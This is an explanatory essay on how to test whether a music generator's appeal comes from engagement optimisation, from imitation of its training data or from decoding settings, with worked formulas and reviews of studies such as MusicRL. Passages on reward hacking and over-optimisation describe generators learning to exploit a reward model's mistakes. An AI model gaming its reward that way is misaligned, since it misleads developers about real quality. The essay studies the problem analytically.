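# Experimental designs that separate engagement optimisation from imitation of training data

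## The two explanations and the terms needed to test them

A music generator is a computer program that produces recorded sound, from short instrumental clips to whole songs with vocals, usually from a written description. Developers build one by training it on a large collection of existing recordings, and many then train it further on listeners' judgements or behaviour. Suppose that one such generator does well on a streaming service. Listeners play its songs to the end 70% of the time, while they finish the average song in its training data only 55% of the time. (The figures are invented.)

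One explanation is engagement optimisation, which means training a model to raise a measure of user behaviour. The developers may have used completion rates to train the generator until listeners became less likely to switch off its songs. The other explanation is imitation, which means training a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples. Songwriters and record labels had their own reasons for early choruses and short introductions long before song generators existed, and a model that imitates successful songs will copy those features too. The songs and their completion rate are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because an early chorus is consistent with both.

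### Learning from examples

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) calculates how many tokens MusicGen, an open system from 2023, uses to represent music. A codec (a separate program that compresses sound) cuts a recording into 50 slices per second and describes each slice with four tokens, each an entry in a table of 2,048 codes. One second of music therefore becomes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip becomes 6,000.

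During training the model receives the tokens so far, together with a text description, and gives a probability to every code that could come next. The training program looks up the code that really does come next and charges a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The program then nudges the model's internal numbers so that the total penalty falls, and it repeats this across the whole collection. Statisticians call this maximising the likelihood of the data. To make a new song, the generator draws codes according to its probabilities and the codec turns them back into sound. (Diffusion models learn to remove noise from recordings instead of predicting the next token, but in this stage they too learn only from examples.)

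Training on likelihood alone does not favour good songs over dull ones, so the model has to copy weak examples as faithfully as strong ones. The essay *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, which describes an attempt to go beyond this kind of training, calls such a model a "passive observer".

Supervised fine-tuning is further imitation on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how language model developers keep the same next-token penalty but switch to carefully prepared questions and answers. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) cites earlier audio projects that took models pretrained on large datasets and continued training them, with the penalty unchanged, on a smaller, high-quality subset. In the streaming example, if developers pick that subset by play count, the generator moves towards popular music even though its training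 objective contains no measure of behaviour.

Testing the imitation explanation requires two more terms. The base model is the generator before the preference or engagement training under study, so it may already have had some supervised fine-tuning. Held-out data are examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. They show what the source sounds like, and a model cannot match them merely by memorising songs from its training data.

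### Turning choices and behaviour into a training signal

Developers can infer from a skipped song that one listener lost patience, but not which of the generator's internal numbers to change, or in which direction. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta met the same problem with engagement figures when training its chat characters. Meta used the usual solution, which is to train a reward model as a stand-in. A reward model learns to predict human preference or behaviour, and its score then guides the generator's training.

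Reward models are often trained on paired choices, in which people hear two clips for the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each clip a score, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person picks the higher-scoring clip. A difference of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. *TuneJury* (2026), an open reward model for music, learned from about 17,500 such pairs.

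User behaviour can replace the choices. Nie and colleagues fitted classifiers to logs of real conversations, including one that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) does something similar with the "love" reactions that people give Meta's assistant. A streaming service could fit the same kind of classifier to skips and completions.

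Once a reward model exists, the generator produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure raises the probability of whatever scored well. Imitation training marks a generator token by token against an existing song. Reward training, as Lambert stresses for text, judges the whole response and offers no particular answer to copy. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, does without the separate reward model and trains the generator straight on the pairs.)

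The score reflects only the data and rules that went into it. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes a case where this went wrong. The project reused code that OpenAI had written for English prose. That code gave a fixed score of −1 to any sample without a full stop in the expected place. The tunes were in ABC notation, which represents melodies as plain text and rarely uses full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the generator had nothing to learn from.

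Even a well-made reward model is only an approximation, and a generator under pressure to raise the score may find outputs that fool it. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, list this "reward hacking" among the method's known weaknesses. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, and they measure the movement by KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

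D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Imagine a reference model that makes ballads and dance tracks equally often, and a tuned model that makes 80% ballads. If each model's output had only those two possibilities, the divergence of the tuned model from the reference would be 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions match. A coefficient, β, sets the price of each unit of divergence, so a large β holds the generator close to where it started. Note that the reference in most music systems is the model from the previous training stage. A small KL divergence then means that the generator stayed near its earlier self, which may or may not have sounded much like human music.

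Preference tuning is further training on judgements of which of several outputs people prefer. Those judgements need not measure engagement, but preference tuning and engagement optimisation can be hard to distinguish in practice. Nie and colleagues wanted to increase engagement and checked for it in user behaviour. Because the behavioural signals were too noisy, however, they took their main reward from trained annotators who compared how engaging the responses seemed.

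### Opinion, behaviour and clean sound

Appeal is a general term for how well an output does with people. Showing that an output has appeal does little to distinguish the two explanations, because different measures of appeal can give different results.

Ratings and paired choices record what people say when asked, whereas engagement is what they do unprompted, such as whether they skip, finish or come back next week. These behaviours also differ from one another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* treats a "love" reaction and retention (being active between days 8 and 14 after first use) as separate events, then tests statistically whether they are associated.

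Engagement also doesn't show that a person is glad of the time spent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it wanted to stop eating. The paper's model splits the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective part decides whether to continue only when the item fails to appeal to the impulsive part. Longer sessions mean happier users if the impulsive part is absent, but when it is present, a platform can lengthen sessions while the user gets less out of them. Similarly, someone who plays a song to the end may not be glad they did, or may have left it playing while washing up.

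General quality, such as clean audio, is distinct from both imitation and engagement optimisation. In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked raters to score production quality (clarity, fidelity, balance of frequencies) separately from enjoyment. The separation is sensible, but listeners do not keep to it very well. Across 500 music clips, people's ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.78 with production quality and at 0.85 with enjoyment. For sound effects, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.58. So a generator could score higher in a listening test largely because its developers removed hiss and muffled vocals, which would tell us little about whether it imitates hits or was trained on engagement.

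Many studies use a predictor's score in place of people's responses, which adds a further gap between the measurement and actual engagement. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares real answers on three online platforms with answers that language models wrote when asked to aim for higher engagement. The models emphasised explicit logical presentation far more than the real high-engagement answers did. The comparison concerns text, and music predictors may fail in quite different ways, but a high predicted score cannot replace a record of what listeners did.

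### Objective, data and decoding

Suppose that half of the training songs in the streaming example are hits, which listeners finish 70% of the time, and half are obscure songs, which they finish 40% of the time. A perfect imitator would produce both kinds in the same proportions, so with the same listeners its completion rate would be the average, 55%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove more generally that a model exactly matching a mixture of sources gets the average of their scores, and so cannot beat the best of them. Plain imitation of the whole collection therefore does not explain the 70% completion rate in the example. A model could reach that rate by three main routes.

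The most obvious difference between the two explanations is the training objective. Reward training can make completions better than the average example, provided that the reward model scores quality accurately.

Selecting the data can have the same effect without any reward. If the imaginary generator is fine-tuned only on the hits and imitates them perfectly, it reaches 70%. A collection scraped from playlists or charts is an engagement-selected corpus, meaning its contents are there because they were already popular, whether or not its collectors intended this.

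Decoding settings change a model's outputs at generation time without further training. The best known is temperature, which when set low makes the model choose the most probable codes more often. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature can make an imitator outperform all of its sources when the sources make different mistakes, because the other sources outvote each one's mistakes. They tested this on chess, where some moves are objectively better than others. It is less clear that the most probable next sound is the one that keeps people listening, and language models tend to repeat themselves when the temperature is too low. Raising guidance strength, another setting, increases the text prompt's effect on the model's prediction but somewhat reduces variety.

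The two routes can overlap. Nie and colleagues use rejection sampling, in which developers score candidate responses, keep the best and fine-tune on those. The fine-tuning step penalises only departures from the chosen examples, which is imitation, but predictions of user behaviour helped to choose them, so the whole procedure counts as engagement optimisation. A reward can also be applied during decoding. Herremans and Roy describe a system that searches possible continuations for those with high scores and leaves the generator unchanged. A company that "only did supervised fine-tuning", or never changed the base model, may therefore still have optimised for engagement. That depends on who or what chose the examples and what score guided the search.

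### How a model was trained and what its songs do

Whether developers trained a song generator for engagement and whether its songs hold listeners longer are separate questions that need different evidence. The first is about the generator's history, so training records can answer it, as can comparisons between versions of the model, though less directly. The second is about an effect on people, and the cleanest way to answer it is to assign listeners at random to different songs and measure how long they listen.

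Whether a model was optimised for engagement is a separate question from whether its output is engaging. A company may train a model to make listeners finish songs, but use a poor reward model and get songs that people skip. Another may train purely by imitation on thirty years of chart music and get songs that are very hard to turn off. A randomised trial in which a new model beats an old one shows that the change of model affected users, but it doesn't show why, because the new model may have fresher data, more fine-tuning and a new reward. Nie and colleagues' development cycle includes supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so a trial of the finished model measures their combined effect.

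### Finding an outcome on which the explanations disagree

High completion is a poor test because we would expect it under either explanation. A good design measures an outcome that should differ depending on which explanation is right.

With access to the model, the simplest test is to compare the generator's completion rate before and after reward training, using the same prompts and decoding settings. The rate should rise if reward training is responsible for the appeal, but should already be high in the base model if imitation is. A second test is to train two generators with the same objective, one on popular songs and the other on a random sample from the same catalogue. Imitation implies that the one trained on popular songs will have a higher completion rate.

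Song length might sometimes help distinguish engagement optimisation from imitation. Short songs are easier to finish, so training a generator to raise completion could make its songs shorter than is typical in its data, whereas faithful imitation should not. If the outputs averaged two minutes and the fine-tuning examples averaged three, that would be only weak evidence of optimisation until someone had checked that the generator can produce three minutes of audio and that the decoding settings do not make it stop early.

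Comparing one company's generator with another's is the weakest option. Modrzejewski and colleagues surveyed the published systems and concluded that the comparisons could not show which design changes produced the reported gains, because the systems differ in data, scale and evaluation. Most developers also do not disclose their training data, so an outsider often cannot say what a faithful imitation of it would sound like.

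## What theory says finished outputs can and cannot show

A short formula exactly describes the best possible result of reward training with a KL penalty. Imitation of selected examples can reach the same result, and when it does, no number of finished songs is enough to determine how the developers trained the generator.

### The best result of reward training

Write p₀(x) for the probability that the base model produces output x, r(x) for the reward of that output, and q for the distribution of the tuned model. Training tries to make

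(average of r(x) under q) − β D(q‖p₀)

as large as possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best q is

q*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) presents it in much the same way. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(q*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) in the objective cancels the terms containing p₀ and leaves β log Z − β D(q‖q*). The first term does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so the objective is largest there.

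The reward therefore scales the base model's existing probabilities. One extra unit of reward makes an output exp(1/β) times as likely relative to the others, which is 2.7 times when β is 1 and only 1.1 times when β is 10. If developers drop the penalty, the best generator produces only the highest-scoring output (or several, if they tie). Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward.

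### An example with three types of song

Imagine a base model that makes only ballads, rock songs and dance tracks. Listeners skip ballads most and dance tracks least, so the reward is 0 for a ballad, 1 for a rock song and 2 for a dance track. The value of β is 1.

| Type | Base share | Reward | Base share × exp(reward) | Tuned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballads | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Rock songs | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
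| Dance tracks | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to 2.79, and dividing each entry by that total gives the tuned shares. The mean reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35. The KL divergence from the base model is about 0.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the objective is 1.03.

A generator that made only dance tracks would earn a mean reward of 2, but its divergence would be 1.61 nats. Subtracting the divergence leaves 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 it would have scored without changing.

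### The same songs from selected data

Now suppose there is no reward. An archivist starts with a catalogue that has the same shares of each song type as the base model's output. The archivist keeps every dance track, 37% of the rock songs and 14% of the ballads, choosing at random within each type. The resulting archive is 18% ballads, 29% rock songs and 53% dance tracks. A developer trains a new generator on it by imitation alone. If the imitation is perfect, this generator has exactly the same distribution as the reward-trained one. Listeners would skip the two generators' songs equally often, and any measure of distance from real music would be the same for both.

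The percentages in the example are exp(−1) and exp(−2). More generally, if each output is kept in a corpus with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β), the corpus has distribution q*, and maximum-likelihood training on it reproduces q*.

Those weights can arise without anyone choosing them deliberately. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks a favourite to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when the next generator imitates such a dataset. In this model, a user picks each of K options with a probability proportional to exp(r). As K grows, the new generator's distribution approaches p₀(x) exp(r(x)), rescaled to add up to 1. After t rounds of picking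 and retraining, the result is the same as reward training with β = 1/t.

The effect is weaker with few options. If listeners in the example chose between only two songs at a time, one round would produce about 35% ballads, 34% rock songs and 30% dance tracks. By the same analysis, one round of picking from K options can multiply the probability of any output by at most K, and an outsider could use this limit. Suppose a company says it fine-tuned a model once on users' picks from sets of four, and dance tracks rose from 5% to 30% of the model's output. Faithful imitation of those picks cannot fully explain this sixfold rise, because it could at most quadruple the share of dance tracks.

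*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) demonstrates the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The experiment repeatedly retrained an image generator on selected samples of its own output, with aeroplanes as the most preferred class. The generator made more and more aeroplanes without any separate reward training. But the equivalence assumes that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses the case where they shift along with the model, so that no single reward describes the whole process.

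Chatbot fiction shows how hard the causes can be to separate. Language models tend to write the same few stories, with lighthouses and characters called Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu traced a general loss of variety to preference tuning, because variety survived supervised fine-tuning and fell under direct preference optimisation. Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data for its later training stages. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites other work that found a major loss during supervised fine-tuning. Liu's finding need not conflict with Hamilton and Mimno's, since Liu measured variety in general and they followed one pattern. But in both cases the evidence came from the training stages or the training data, and a reader could not have worked out the cause from the stories alone.

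Comparing the finished model with its base model can show which outputs the change favoured, but not how the developers brought it about. Herremans and Roy rearrange the formula so that β log(q*(x)/p₀(x)) gives the reward up to a constant. In the example, the logarithms of the three ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, one unit apart, just as the rewards were. Yet the generator trained on the archive gives the same three numbers, although it was trained without a reward.

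### Sharper sampling

Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5, the base shares of the three song types become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The share of dance tracks, which listeners like best, falls by almost half, and the mean reward drops from 0.70 to 0.45. Lowering the temperature is easy to tell apart from reward training here because it favours the most common songs, which are the least liked, while reward training favours the songs people like.

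If the rewards are swapped, so that ballads earn 2 and dance tracks 0, the difference between the two methods nearly vanishes. Reward training with β = 1 gives 78% ballads, 17% rock songs and 4% dance tracks, while sampling the untuned base model at a temperature of one third gives 78%, 17% and 5%. In a thousand songs, the gap would be about eight dance tracks, which could easily arise by chance.

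The match can even be exact. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that if the reward is β(α − 1) log p₀(x), where p₀ is the base model's distribution, the best result of training is p₀(x) raised to the power α and rescaled. Rewarding a generator for outputs that are already probable under the base model is therefore the same as sharpening the base model.

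People may in fact hand out rewards of this kind. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of chatbot responses that had equal ratings for correctness, and checked whether raters still found the more predictable response more helpful. They did. The fitted weight on predictability was 0.57 with one base model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another. If the reward is true quality plus b log p₀(x), the best result of training is

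p₀(x)^(1 + b/β) exp(quality/β), rescaled.

When b and β are both 0.5, the exponent on p₀ is 2. Among jokes or songs of equal quality, the tuned model's probabilities are then proportional to the square of the base model's.

I would not put the fitted weights directly into that exponent, because the study measured log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. Predictable responses may also just be clearer, which a correctness rating would not measure. But if the bias exists for music, much of a preference-tuned generator's appeal could come from sharpening that its developers could have achieved without any ratings.

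A temperature setting works on one token at a time, while the formula concerns whole songs, and Karan and Du (2025) show in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the results differ. In an example adapted from theirs, a tune has two notes, and the base model plays AB 40% of the time, BA 30% and BB 30%. If the probabilities of whole tunes are squared, AB remains the most common and rises to 47%. A temperature of 0.5 applied note by note favours B as the first note, because 60% of tunes start with it, so AB falls to 31%.

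Karan and Du used whole-output sharpening to study whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities, a question much like the one about songs. They sampled from untuned models in a way meant to follow p₀ raised to a power. The results on maths, coding and science questions nearly matched those of models trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) takes this as strong support for the view that the base model already had the abilities.

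Talwar and colleagues dispute part of the explanation. They found that samplers of this type do not reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computing, and that simply keeping the most probable candidates reproduces most of one sampler's gains. When they fine-tuned models to approximate the sharpened distribution much more closely, accuracy exceeded that of ordinary low-temperature sampling only if the base model already suited the task reasonably well.

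This is roughly what we would expect from the mathematics. As the power rises, the mean reward increases only while reward and log-probability are positively correlated among the model's outputs. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly checks whether correct answers have higher log-probability than wrong ones. For songs, the corresponding question is whether listeners prefer the more probable ones. The answer may well depend on how far the power is raised. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes from earlier work that the quality of text falls at both ends of the probability range.

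### Whether imitation can beat its training data

The claim that text from a likelihood-trained model "cannot improve on the training data" is true only under narrow conditions, though the essay *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* states it without qualification. A song generator that beats all its sources therefore does not necessarily owe its success to a reward.

The clearest counterexample is the chess experiment in *Transcendence*. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict the next move in human games, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at temperatures close to zero. At ordinary temperatures, neither clearly exceeded the rating limit of its training data. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour its most probable moves, which reduces the effect of individual players'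 blunders. The benefit was concentrated in a few positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Moves in its data varied less, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the majority vote had fewer individual errors to cancel. That is plausible, but three models are a small sample.

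In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more control over the errors because they made up the facts. In one experiment, each of 100 simulated experts knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model that imitated all of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed near the experts' own level at temperature 1. Voting does not help with mistakes that the experts share. If most producers in a collection bury the vocals, a model that imitates them will bury the vocals more reliably at a low temperature.

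Abreu and colleagues also describe how an imitator can beat every one of its sources without a low temperature. The proof that imitation cannot beat its best source assumes that all sources respond to the same prompts equally often, but real sources specialise. A jazz label releases mostly jazz and a metal label mostly metal, so a faithful imitator of both will do better than either label on a mixture of requests. It might also combine what it learns from each, as some models in the study combined facts from different experts to answer questions that no single expert could.

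If a generator's songs do better than the average song in its data, or even better than any one label's songs, we cannot conclude that it had reward training, because imitation alone can average out errors in the data. This works when the sources are aiming at the same thing, as singers are when they try to stay in tune. But people may love a particular song for something that most other songs lack, and then sampling at a low temperature would remove it.

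### Averaged faces, prompts and guidance

Averaging can sometimes create appeal where there is no correct answer. Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman reported in 1990 that people rated composite faces, made by averaging digitised photographs, as more attractive than almost all of the faces that went into them. If songs are at all like faces, then a generator with unusually typical melodies and arrangements could please people without a reward and without a corpus of hits. (Averaging the recordings themselves would just play them all at once.)

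Typicality is not the only thing that makes a face attractive. In 1994 David Perrett and colleagues found that people preferred a composite of the most attractive faces to a composite of all the faces. They liked the attractive composite even more when a computer exaggerated its differences from the other one.

Classifier-free guidance, the usual method behind a guidance setting, does something similar to this exaggeration. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then moves further in the direction in which the prompt changed the prediction. At guidance strength w, it aims roughly at

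p₀(x) × P(prompt | x)^w, rescaled,

where P(prompt | x) is the probability that a song like x would have that description in the training data. Ordinary prompting corresponds to w = 1. This has the same form as the optimum of reward training, with w log P(prompt | x) in place of r(x)/β.

Suppose the captions in the training data call 10% of ballads, 27% of rock songs and 74% of dance tracks "hits". If we ask the untuned base model for hits, it makes 18% ballads, 29% rock songs and 53% dance tracks, the same shares as the tuned model. If we double the guidance strength, the share of dance tracks rises to about 80%, as it would if we halved β in reward training.

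*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* considers one such trick, training on rated text and then prompting for "5 stars". The essay predicts that this would probably fail because quality is too subtle for a label to capture, but doesn't test the prediction. Guidance can raise appeal only if the words in the prompt are related to what people like. Raising the guidance for "sad cello" should make the music sadder and more cello-like, which people may or may not prefer.

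### Rare songs, and where the theory breaks down

The formula multiplies base probabilities, so in the ideal case reward training can never produce a song to which the base model gives zero probability. This rules out very little, because a typical generator gives some tiny probability to nearly every sequence of codes, including ones that sound like static. "Leaving the distribution" of the base model therefore means producing outputs that the base model would rarely produce.

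That can still be a long way. If the base model makes a type of song once in a million attempts, and that type's reward is 10 units above all the others, then with β = 1 its weight grows by a factor of about 22,000 and it becomes roughly one song in 46. The equivalence with selected data can fail in practice here, because an archivist who draws only 10,000 songs from the base model will almost certainly have none of this type to keep. Repeated rounds of selection can reach further, because each starts from the previous round's generator. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with endless rounds and no fresh data, the generator converges on the highest-reward outputs that the first model could already produce.

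The exponential applies equally to the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates static by 10 units, one song in 46 may be static. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) mentions evidence that a KL penalty lets developers get a higher score from the reward model at the same divergence, but no more true reward. It is therefore important to measure appeal and drift together, because a rising score could mean either better songs or worse mistakes.

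Odd outputs that score well but that nobody likes are therefore a useful clue that reward training took place, since people choosing songs by ear would have little reason to put them in a corpus. But they don't prove it, because developers can also use a reward model to filter training data. Ferbach and colleagues cite LAION-Aesthetics, an image dataset whose creators filtered it with a model trained on human ratings.

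The theory also assumes that training reaches its optimum. When it doesn't, imitation and reward training may miss the same target in different ways. Imitation minimises the divergence of the data from the model, D(data‖model), which is large if the generator leaves out any kind of song that is in the data. Reward training minimises D(model‖q*), which is large if the generator makes songs that are very rare under q*, but can stay small if it leaves out some kinds of song. A generator with limited capacity may therefore produce less variety after reward training than after imitation. An outsider would struggle to use this difference to tell the two apart, because sampling at a low temperature also reduces variety.

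### What each explanation predicts

We can learn more by changing the generator and seeing how its appeal changes. The table below assumes that a generator's songs have high completion rates and that a single explanation fully accounts for them. Each change leaves everything else the same, including the prompts and the listeners. All three explanations probably apply to real generators, so the size of each effect will matter as well as its direction.

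Shuffling the ratings, as in the third row, should remove any benefit that came from what listeners liked. But Talwar and colleagues cite work in which language models got better at maths even when the reward had little or no positive relation to correctness. If a song generator improved after training on shuffled ratings, sharpening would be a more likely cause than the ratings.

| Change | Imitation of popular songs | Reward training | Decoding settings |
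|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tuning and return to the base model | Completion stays high | Completion falls to the base model's level | Completion stays high |
| Change the data from popular songs to a random sample of the same catalogue, then repeat any tuning | Completion falls to the catalogue's average | Completion falls little, if the new base model still makes songs that the reward favours | Completion stays high only if sharpening or guidance still favours songs that people like |
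| Change the reward by shuffling the ratings, then repeat the tuning | No change | The gain from tuning disappears | No change |
| Change the decoding to temperature 1 with no extra guidance | Completion stays high | Completion stays high | Completion falls to the average of the training data |

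## Comparing a base generator with its preference-tuned version

The music studies that compared a base generator with its preference-tuned version found the tuned version more appealing, but few included the controls needed to explain why.

### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter copies the base model and tunes only the copy, so both versions have the same training history up to that point. Each version then generates one clip for every prompt in a set not used in the tuning, with the same temperature, guidance strength and clip length. Listeners hear the two clips for each prompt in random order, without knowing which model made which, and choose one or rate both.

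Details unrelated to tuning can easily change the result. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) turned ten piano pieces from written notes into sound with five sets of recorded piano samples. A program that predicts how much people will enjoy a clip, on a scale of 1 to 10, gave the same notes an average of 5.3 with one set and 6.6 with another. An experimenter who changed the piano sound between the base and tuned models could have mistaken this difference for an effect of tuning.

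Preference tuning can concentrate a model's output on its most probable responses, much as lowering the temperature does. The experimenter should therefore also run the base model at several other temperatures, to see whether its output at any of them is as appealing as the tuned model's.

It also helps to save checkpoints, which are copies of the model taken at intervals during training. With only the first and last versions, we can't tell whether appeal rose steadily or peaked early and then fell. Checkpoints also show whether other features of the songs, such as variety, changed at the same time.

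### Three tuned versions of MusicLM

Cideron, Girgin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first large comparison of this kind in *MusicRL* (2024). They started from MusicLM, which makes 30-second music clips from text descriptions.

Google had put MusicLM on a public website. For each prompt, a user received two 20-second clips and could give one a trophy. The site gave no instructions about what to listen for. After discarding choices by people who had not listened to both clips, the team had 300,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on 285,000 and tested it on the rest, where it predicted the user's choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When members of the team judged 156 pairs themselves, they also agreed with the users only 60% of the time.

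The team then tuned three versions of MusicLM with the same procedure but different rewards. For the first, they combined two automatic scores, one for audio quality and one for how well the clip matched the prompt. For the second, they used the reward model trained on user choices. For the third, they tuned the first version further on user choices.

| Version | Reward | Training steps | Win rate against MusicLM | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
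|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | None | None | n/a | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | Audio quality and text match | 10,000 | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | User choices | 2,000 | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | Audio quality and text match, then user choices | 10,000, then 1,000 | 87% | 3.82 |

The judges were experienced listeners, not users of the website. For each pair of models, three of them rated both clips for each of 101 prompts. The win rates leave out ties. MusicRL-R, for example, won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%, so its win rate is 83% (65 out of 78).

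These figures don't establish that the quality and text scores worked better than user choices. If the Bradley–Terry formula fitted the results exactly, MusicRL-R would beat MusicRL-U about 63% of the time, but raters who compared the two directly found them about equally good. Raters were also told to consider text match and audio quality as well as overall appeal, and MusicRL-R had been trained on scores for the first two.

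Website users seem to have cared about things other than prompt match and audio quality. They gave the trophy to the clip with the better automatic score for prompt match only 51.6% of the time, and to the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time. When Cideron and colleagues trained reward models on only three to five seconds of each clip, accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. A few seconds should be enough to hear hiss or distortion, so they infer that users were also responding to something that takes longer to hear.

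MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R in 66% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is the best evidence that tuning on user choices helped. The two models differ only by 1,000 steps of tuning on the user-choice reward, during which the quality score rose slightly and the text score fell slightly.

### Signs of over-optimisation

Tuning on user choices raised the user-choice reward model's average score from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase implies that people should prefer the tuned clip about 95% of the time, but raters preferred the tuned model, MusicRL-U, only 74% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the raters were different people from the users and the top score may belong to a later checkpoint than the one the raters heard. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if the generator had partly learned to exploit the reward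 model's mistakes.

Tuning on user choices at first lowered the text-match score only a little, from 0.58 to 0.55, but further tuning lowered it drastically. Cideron and colleagues estimate that over-optimisation on the user-choice reward sets in before 2,000 steps, which is where they stopped training MusicRL-U. Clips from another version, tuned only on audio quality, began to score lower with the user-choice reward model after 10,000 steps.

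The team chose each version's checkpoint by looking at the scores and listening to the clips. This is a sensible way to build a product, but the win rates therefore reflect each version near its best, and tuning for longer might have made the music worse. The study also did not measure how varied the tuned models' clips were, so we don't know whether the higher ratings came with less variety.

### What tuning without new audio rules out

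During reward training, MusicLM received only text prompts and scores for its own clips, with no real recordings to copy. Imitation of songs added at that stage therefore cannot explain why listeners preferred the tuned versions, as it could have if the developers had fine-tuned the model on a playlist of hits.

The tuned models may still appeal to listeners because of imitation learned at an earlier stage. If MusicLM learned to imitate hits from its original training data, the reward may only have made it do so more often.

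Real music also entered the tuning by less obvious routes. The audio-quality score came from a model trained partly on human-made recordings, and the text-match score from one trained on existing music and its descriptions. Many of the prompts came from a language model's descriptions of 150,000 popular songs, so the generator practised on requests for popular music. MusicRL-U is the cleaner case because users had chosen only between generated clips, but even its reward model started from MusicLM's weights. (A reward model trained from scratch did no better than chance.)

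A trophy records which of two clips a user preferred on one occasion. It doesn't record whether the user replayed the clip or came back to the website the next day, so MusicRL-U is an example of preference tuning, not engagement optimisation. The two could lead to different music even if users always gave the trophy to the clip they really preferred. Someone who finds both clips dull may give a trophy to the less dull one and never return. A generator that made the same excellent dance track for every vaguely worded prompt might win most of its comparisons but bore anyone who used it for a week.

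### Tuning a piano model on predicted enjoyment

Jonason and colleagues ran a much smaller study, but they knew what was in the base model's training data because they trained the model from scratch. It was a piano model, trained on files that store notes rather than sound. They then tuned it to raise its enjoyment score from Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, the rating predictor by Tjandra and colleagues.

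At each step, the model generated eight pieces for each of eight prompts, and software rendered them as ten-second piano recordings. Each prompt contained only a random tempo and time signature. Training raised the probability of pieces that scored above the average for their prompt, with a KL penalty. As in MusicRL, the tuning used no existing music. The run took 200 steps and 50 minutes on one graphics card.

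Fourteen people from a computer science department then rated unlabelled clips from both models for enjoyment, giving 399 usable ratings. The base model averaged 4.1 out of 10, and the tuned model scored 1.2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.8. The interval is probably too narrow, because all the clips came from the same 15 prompts and the published statistical model accounts for differences between listeners but not between prompts.

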